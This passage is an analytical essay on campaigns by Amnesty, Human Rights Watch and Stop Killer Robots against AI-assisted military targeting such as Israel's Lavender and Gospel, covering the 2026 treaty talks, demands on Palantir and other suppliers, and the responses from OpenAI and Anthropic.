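By 2025 the Stop Killer Robots coalition had acknowledged, in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General* on military AI other than autonomous weapons, that a treaty on those weapons alone "may not be enough". It argued that strikes with only nominal human approval are not far removed from autonomous ones, and warned that an army could connect a decision-support system to a weapon that attacks everyone the system lists. It wanted states to adapt the rules developed for autonomous weapons to these other tools and to consider further treaties.

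In June 2026 Human Rights Watch joined Stop Killer Robots in a more specific demand for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. The moratorium would last until states had rules ensuring, among other things, that systems do not work faster than their users can think and that decisions to kill are not automated in practice. Human Rights Watch classes Lavender and Gospel as tools that draw inferences from data, and it continued to call separately for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Amnesty signed a joint statement with other organisations the same month.

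The moratorium would avoid the argument over whether a hurried approval counts as a command, but it would start a new one over the word "basis". The IDF describes Lavender as only a database, so it could claim that AI is never the basis of its decisions. Human Rights Watch also wants states to disclose how they use AI in attacks. Outsiders could not check such a claim without that information.

### Whether the machines are to blame

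Some experts think attention to the software distracts from the people who set the rules. David Omand, a former head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, told a webinar in spring 2024, "If things are going wrong, it's because human beings have the wrong rules". The National reports that he also advised against jumping to conclusions, because the Israeli military had not given independent experts access to its system.

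Critics of Israel's conduct have made similar points. In +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch says the technology is a problem but people decide how to use it. The technology journalist Brian Merchant argues that AI gives armies a rationale for violence they already wanted to commit.

The reported facts support much of this. Officers chose Lavender's threshold, and the army set the limits on civilian deaths and allowed attacks on family homes. Even if Lavender had never misidentified anyone, those rules would have led to the deaths of suspects' relatives and neighbours. An army that drew up its target lists by hand could have followed the same rules.

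It would have been much slower, though, and campaigners see speed as part of the harm. Stop Killer Robots objects to militaries pursuing a pace "beyond human cognition". Legally, what counts as a feasible precaution can depend on how much time an attacker has, but Human Rights Watch argues that an army cannot use time pressure as an excuse when it created that pressure by choosing a fast AI-based method. If the IDF could have produced fewer targets and given analysts longer to check each one, the lack of time would not justify a 20-second check.

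Campaigners also worry that the software divides responsibility among too many people. Engineers label the training data, an officer sets the threshold, an analyst approves the name and a commander orders the strike, and each may assume that someone else has checked whether the man is a militant. Human Rights Watch adds that users often cannot see how a system reached its output. Ben Saul, the UN special rapporteur on human rights and counterterrorism, told +972 Magazine that relying too heavily on these systems makes the destruction appear rational.

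Omand's point is a good reason to investigate commanders, but the tools may still need rules of their own. One of the rules people set was that Lavender's results could be accepted without checking. The objection is stronger against the idea that a treaty on autonomous weapons would have prevented the deaths. The law already required the army to verify its targets and weigh civilian harm, and Amnesty's treaty would not have changed the number of civilian deaths that commanders were willing to accept.

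### Where the treaty talks stand

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has separate protocols for particular types of weapon. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. Their review conference in December 2021 ended without agreement after opposition, notably from Russia and the United States, according to Amnesty International UK's *Geneva*.

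In August 2024 UN Secretary-General António Guterres published the report for which Amnesty had written its submission, and called for a treaty by 2026. Stop Killer Robots counted 47 of the 58 submissions from states or groups of states as supporting some form of prohibition or regulation, and listed Israel among the countries opposed or undecided. At expert talks that month, Israel, India, Russia and the United States opposed language they considered too restrictive, as Klare and Liang reported in *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* (2024).

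Supporters also began to use the General Assembly, where one state cannot block a decision. Officials from 96 countries attended its first meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). Verity Cole, an Amnesty campaigner, told the meeting that the need for robust international law was growing more urgent, Common Dreams reported. The same month, Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) said the consensus rule would probably prevent the convention's members from agreeing to negotiate.

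Before the next review conference, held in Geneva in November 2026, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people "whether by design or in practice", which is close to Amnesty's demand. Stop Killer Robots said that 130 countries supported a binding instrument and about a dozen, including Israel, opposed one, according to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*.

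A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), Magnus Løvold, who followed the talks in Geneva, describes how the proposal was weakened. To win over Russia and the United States, supporters first gave up the commitment to a binding protocol. At about two in the morning on the last night, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions.

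The final agreement provides for two more years of talks and leaves open whether any new rules will be binding. Israel was among the large arms producers that opposed binding rules, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, though Løvold says Russia and the United States were mainly responsible for the changes to the text. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

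Løvold concludes that states wanting binding rules will now have to pursue them elsewhere. A treaty negotiated through the General Assembly would bind only the countries that joined it, so Israel could stay out. Campaigners would also have to decide how much the treaty should cover. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* still distinguished the autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine from the military AI that reports had linked to civilian harm in Gaza. After the conference, the coalition's director, Nicole van Rooijen, described "AI in the targeting cycle" as a form of autonomous weapons technology. A treaty covering AI in the targeting cycle could include Lavender, but it would probably lose the support of some states developing similar tools.

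## Amnesty's 2025 and 2026 demands to stop supplying military AI

A treaty would take years to negotiate, and in the meantime Amnesty has pressed the companies that supply armies with AI. In September 2025 it asked states and companies to end technology sales that support Israel's military. In June 2026 it helped write a joint statement against the use of AI in military targeting anywhere.

### The September 2025 briefing

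Amnesty International's *Pull the Plug on the Political Economy Enabling Israel's Crimes* came out on 18 September 2025, the UN General Assembly's deadline for Israel to leave the occupied Palestinian territory. Amnesty names 15 companies that it believes contribute to what it considers Israel's genocide, apartheid or unlawful occupation. Boeing, Lockheed Martin and the Israeli firms Elbit Systems, Rafael and Israel Aerospace Industries supply weapons and aircraft. Hikvision, Corsight and Palantir supply surveillance technology or software. The others are the train manufacturer CAF, the water company Mekorot, the machinery maker HD Hyundai, and the travel sites Airbnb, Booking.com, Expedia and TripAdvisor.

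Amnesty wrote to 13 of the companies in 2025, and five replied. Elbit answered that it supplies "a sovereign, unsanctioned government" and that there is no legal basis for restricting its sales.

On technology, Amnesty asks states to ban the supply to Israel of all surveillance equipment and "any" AI, cloud infrastructure and other IT, "especially" if it supports surveillance, policing, security or military activity. Read literally, this would include a hospital's servers. Amnesty's demand on companies covers only technology that supports those activities. Its press release (Amnesty International, 2025) used the narrower wording for states too, so Amnesty probably meant the narrower ban.

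None of the 15 is a major cloud provider. Amnesty instead asks states to investigate how surveillance, AI and cloud companies may be contributing to Israel's violations, and to investigate every company named in a report by UN special rapporteur Francesca Albanese.

Amnesty bases its demands of companies on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. They are not legally binding, but they are the usual standard for judging companies. Under the principles, a company that causes or contributes to abuses should stop and help to remedy the harm. If it cannot prevent its contribution, it should not do the work. A company whose products are only linked to a customer's abuses should use its influence to end them. Amnesty also warns that many countries can prosecute managers for complicity in international crimes.

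Amnesty wants its measures to stay in place until each company can show that it is not contributing to Israel's violations. A company may be unable to show this if its military contracts are secret.

### Hikvision, Corsight and Palantir

Amnesty has the most evidence of its own about Hikvision, a Chinese manufacturer of surveillance cameras. The briefing relies on *Automated Apartheid*, which did not cover Gaza, so this evidence supports a claim about controlling Palestinians' movement, not about air strikes. Amnesty asks Hikvision to stop selling biometric surveillance products to the Israeli government, directly or through others. Hikvision did not answer a letter that Amnesty sent in February 2023.

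Amnesty says facial recognition software from the Israeli company Corsight powered Israel's surveillance operations in Gaza, and that Corsight reportedly supplied it from the start of the war. The briefing cites no source for either statement. Amnesty asks Corsight to stop selling facial recognition to the Israeli government. It received no answer to the letter it sent the company in August 2025.

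Palantir is an American company whose software combines and analyses large amounts of data. Amnesty's main source on it is a January 2024 Bloomberg article, which reported that Palantir and Israel's Defence Ministry had agreed to use the company's technology for "war-related missions". *Palantir Technologies Inc*, a critical profile by the Quaker organisation AFSC, quotes Palantir as reporting high demand from Israel for new tools that month. Palantir does not hide the partnership, but Amnesty's briefing does not identify which Palantir products the Israeli military uses, which units use them or for what.

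Amnesty asks more of Palantir than of the other two companies. It wants Palantir to end its work with every part of the Israeli military and to publish plans for preventing its products from being used in genocide, apartheid and occupation. It also asks states, public institutions and investors to use their influence over all three companies, for example by selling shares, refusing to buy from them and barring them from trade fairs.

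Amnesty does not connect any of these companies to Lavender or Gospel. The Guiding Principles don't require it to, but to establish more than a link, it does need to show what a product did. Amnesty says it has evidence of each company's "contribution", but in its passage on Palantir it says only that the company's products are "linked" to military activity in Gaza. The demand that Palantir stop immediately fits a finding of contribution, but the evidence supports only a link.

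### Palantir's replies

Palantir answered Amnesty on 4 September 2025. Amnesty attached the letter to the briefing but did not discuss it in the text. The company had explained its position that spring in letters to two other critics.

In April, Palantir (2025) told the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which collects companies' responses to allegations of abuse, that it had no relationship to Gospel or Lavender. It said both systems predated its partnership with the Defence Ministry. The known dates fit this, since the IDF first used Gospel in 2021 and Palantir says it began working for the ministry only after 7 October 2023.

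In May Palantir repeated the denial to Albanese in its *Response to the UN SRHRP Letter* (2025). Albanese had written that there were reasonable grounds to believe Israel was using Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform in Gaza, and had described the platform as supporting target identification. Palantir treated this as a claim that it had developed Gospel and Lavender, and called that claim false. It did not say whether its platform helps Israeli forces choose targets in some other way, only that it supports its Israeli partners "across a multitude of mission sets, programs, and contexts".

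Palantir therefore denied an accusation that Amnesty never made. But its other arguments apply to the briefing. The company says it complies with humanitarian law and that critics have wrongly taken its public support for Israel as evidence of wrongdoing. In the April letter, it also objected to treating genocide as established when no court had ruled on it.

Amnesty has since tried to use Britain's influence over Palantir, which supplies a data platform to the National Health Service in England. In March 2026, Amnesty International's *UK/Global* (2026) backed a call by the health workers' organisation Medact for NHS England to cancel the contract. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee also concluded that the government should end the contract, citing the company's support for "highly controversial policies and activities". Amnesty International UK welcomed that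 conclusion and said Palantir's software contributes to genocide, which is a stronger claim than the briefing's evidence supports.

### The June 2026 joint statement

Amnesty wrote the joint statement with Access Now, a digital rights organisation, according to Access Now's *Sign on form for statement on AI in warfare* (2026). They published it on 15 June 2026, as CADE's *Rights groups call for halt to AI use in military* (2026) reports, and Amnesty's US branch posted it a day later. Access Now's *Joint statement on AI in warfare* lists as signatories 137 organisations, including Stop Killer Robots, and more than 160 individuals. Dozens of the individuals work for Google or its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and several for OpenAI. Human Rights Watch is not on the list.

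The signatories ask technology companies to:

- refuse or stop fulfilling contracts with armies and armed groups that commit "possible violations" of international law
- stop selling, servicing or exporting AI decision-support systems for kill chains and for targeting people, including systems that generate targets or identify people from a distance
- stop selling AI decision-support systems for non-lethal use in military decision-making until real accountability, meaningful human control, oversight and transparency are possible

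They ask states to:

- halt the use of AI tools in military targeting and comply with international law
- disclose how they currently use AI in hostilities

The copy of Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) on the organization's US website lists the two demands about sales among those addressed to states. This is probably an editing mistake, because their wording fits companies better.

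These demands would cover Lavender and Gospel, which Amnesty's proposed treaty probably would not. They also go beyond Israel, since few armies that have fought recently could show that they had committed no "possible" violation. The demand about contracts would therefore rule out most of the world's active militaries as customers.

Only the demand about non-lethal systems has an end point. The signatories say human control is impossible "at present", which implies it might become possible, but they do not say when companies could resume selling targeting systems or states could resume using them. Human Rights Watch, by contrast, wants a moratorium on AI-based targeting until states agree on specific rules.

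The statement names the systems Lavender, Where's Daddy? and Gospel. The signatories call the attacks on Gaza genocidal without qualification, but they hedge their claims about the technology. They write that the three systems "may contribute" to concealing international crimes, and that Microsoft, Google, Palantir and others "may have contributed to or enabled" Israel's access to data storage and analysis. They do not say that any of these companies built or hosted Lavender or Gospel.

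### The comparison with Iran

The signatories present Gaza as the example that the United States and Israel followed when they attacked Iran in 2026. They write that the two countries reportedly struck nearly 2,000 targets in the first 48 hours. They cite an NBC investigation that found that two AI tools played a role in the attacks: Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, and the Maven Smart System, a US military platform built by Palantir. They also cite media reports and US Defense Department statements that AI sped up the American strikes.

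The signatories acknowledge that much is still unclear about what AI did in these attacks. JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* leaves out this caution and reports them as saying that AI tools enabled the strikes on nearly 2,000 targets.

The number of targets alone is weak evidence of dependence on AI. Israel hit 1,500 targets in the first 48 hours of the Gaza war, when it still had a list of targets approved before the fighting. Planners with months to prepare can assemble a long list without AI, although AI may also have helped. A fast pace that continued after the prepared targets ran out, as happened in Gaza, would be better evidence.

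The systems also differ. Lavender reportedly rates people by their resemblance to known militants. A language model works with text and could summarise intelligence reports or rank targets that others have suggested. It might invent a detail or miss a contradiction, which are not errors the officers described in Lavender. The US military's current system grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017, before Israel first used Gospel in combat. The two campaigns may therefore resemble each other without one having copied the other. The signatories do not identify a strike in Iran in which an AI error or a hurried check led to civilian deaths.

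### The case against human review

Armies and companies usually answer concerns about AI targeting by promising a human in the loop, a person who must approve the system's output before anyone acts on it. The signatories reject this as a safeguard. They argue that AI produces targets so quickly that people can do little more than approve them. The approval makes the attack look objective because the recommendation came from a computer. Responsibility also becomes harder to assign when software, reviewers and commanders are all involved. In their view, the human in the loop therefore makes killing at scale easier to accept without preventing it.

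The evidence from Gaza is strongest on speed. Officers described checks of about 20 seconds, and the army hit thousands of targets in weeks. A large military could still review that many targets carefully. If each of 1,000 daily targets needed an hour of an analyst's time, it would need 125 analysts working eight-hour shifts. The officers say the Israeli army instead gave permission to accept Lavender's results without examining the underlying intelligence. The IDF denies this, but if it is true, the review failed because of an order as well as a lack of time.

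There is less evidence that the software's apparent objectivity misled anyone, though the risk is plausible because a score looks like a measurement. In the interview "Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system", Taylor Kate Woodcock describes Lavender's score as a probability of belonging or being close to a militant group, while Rainer Rehak, who also signed the joint statement, describes it as a statistical likeness to known cases. An analyst in a hurry could easily confuse the two. But officers who had orders to accept the results did not have to believe in them. To tell whether officers accepted the results because they trusted the software or because they were ordered to, researchers would need to see how often analysts rejected a recommendation when they were free to do so.

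The signatories argue that opaque systems could make it impossible to attribute responsibility for errors, yet they also demand criminal responsibility for those who choose to deploy AI systems used to commit international crimes. That demand makes sense only if investigators can identify these people. Software could even help them, since it can record who set a threshold, who approved a name and how long the approval took, but armies keep such records secret. The demand that states disclose how they use AI might help more than a general warning about opacity.

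The conclusion is broader than the evidence. According to accounts from Gaza, one army's review became a formality for one class of targets, but this does not show that every review must. The signatories describe a conditional danger, which arises when armies use AI so quickly and routinely that review "risks becoming a rubber stamp". An army that limited the number of targets, gave analysts the underlying intelligence and measured how often they rejected targets would not meet that condition.

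The signatories could reply that armies buy these tools for speed and will not give that speed up. They do argue that promises of human review help to normalise military AI. This is a good reason to distrust the promises of an army that publishes nothing about its reviews, but a weaker reason to conclude that no review could work.

### The case that AI makes attacks more precise

The IDF says its tools reduce errors, and Palantir says its software leaves the most serious decisions to human experts. By November 2026, Palantir was emphasising civilian protection in its sales pitch, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). AI could plausibly help protect civilians, for instance by checking a target list against the locations of hospitals or detecting that a family has returned to a house.

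The signatories answer that real deployments have made war more violent. The destruction in Gaza supports them to some extent, but the army also loosened its limits on civilian deaths, so the software's own effect is unclear. A reported accuracy test of Lavender found an error rate of about 10 per cent, but nobody has published the error rate of analysts who chose similar targets without it. Even a more accurate system could lead to more deaths if an army used it to attack more people in their homes.

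A drawback of the demand about non-lethal systems is that it would stop companies from selling armies a tool meant to warn planners about civilians, at least until the signatories' conditions were met. In Access Now's release *AI-accelerated warfare must stop*, staff member Marwa Fatafta argues that the violence in Gaza, Lebanon and Iran "shatters any claim" that these systems can be used responsibly. But Giulio Coppi, also of Access Now, allows for the possibility of a better design, saying in the same release that military AI should either be designed to reduce risks to civilians or not be developed at all.

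### The letters to OpenAI and Anthropic

On 5 May 2026 Amnesty wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about the military use of generative AI, which produces text or images. OpenAI replied a week later, but Anthropic had not replied by the time Amnesty published OpenAI's letter, according to Amnesty International's *Global* (2026).

In its reply, OpenAI (2026) argues that the use of AI in conflict is increasingly unavoidable and that the focus should be on reducing the harm. It says its agreement with the US military forbids using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons or for "high-stakes automated decisions", and also bans illegal activity. OpenAI says it will also build in technical barriers that refuse or redirect prohibited requests, and that its staff will work alongside the military to spot problems. If it finds a breach, it says it will work with the military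 to correct it.

A system like Lavender might comply with all three limits. The people it rated lived in Gaza, so an American version aimed at foreigners would not be domestic surveillance. It would not direct an autonomous weapon, because a person would order the strike. Whether it made an automated decision would depend on how much human review OpenAI considers appropriate, which the letter does not define. According to Gizmodo, Sarah Shoker, a former OpenAI researcher who later signed the joint statement, has written that the defence industry has not agreed on what adequate human supervision of autonomous weapons means in practice. OpenAI's letter does not mention Gaza, Iran or software that recommends targets.

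It is also unclear how much control OpenAI would have. In March 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the company does not "get to make operational decisions" about the Pentagon's use of its technology, according to a source quoted in Good Morning America's *OpenAI can't 'make operational decisions' on military's use of tech, CEO says* (2026). This is consistent with the letter, since a company can block some requests without choosing targets. But the judgements that Amnesty worries about most, such as whether the evidence against a person is good enough, are operational. In a later statement, OpenAI said many of the biggest questions about AI in national security should be settled democratically, and that it supports legislation on some of the riskiest military uses.

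The joint statement's signatories also doubt that companies can control their products after signing a military contract. They cite reports that Google and Amazon suspended their usual terms of service in contracts with the Israeli government. Suppliers can sometimes intervene, though, as Microsoft did in September 2025 when it restricted an Israeli military unit's access to its services.

As their other example, the signatories quote Anthropic's statement that today's AI systems are "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", which supports their concern about reliability. But Anthropic was writing about weapons that act without a person's command, whereas Claude reportedly supported people planning the strikes on Iran. Anthropic had also asked the Pentagon to rule out certain uses of Claude, and the Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. A US appeals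 court upheld that designation in September 2026, although a court in California had found a parallel one unconstitutional, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).
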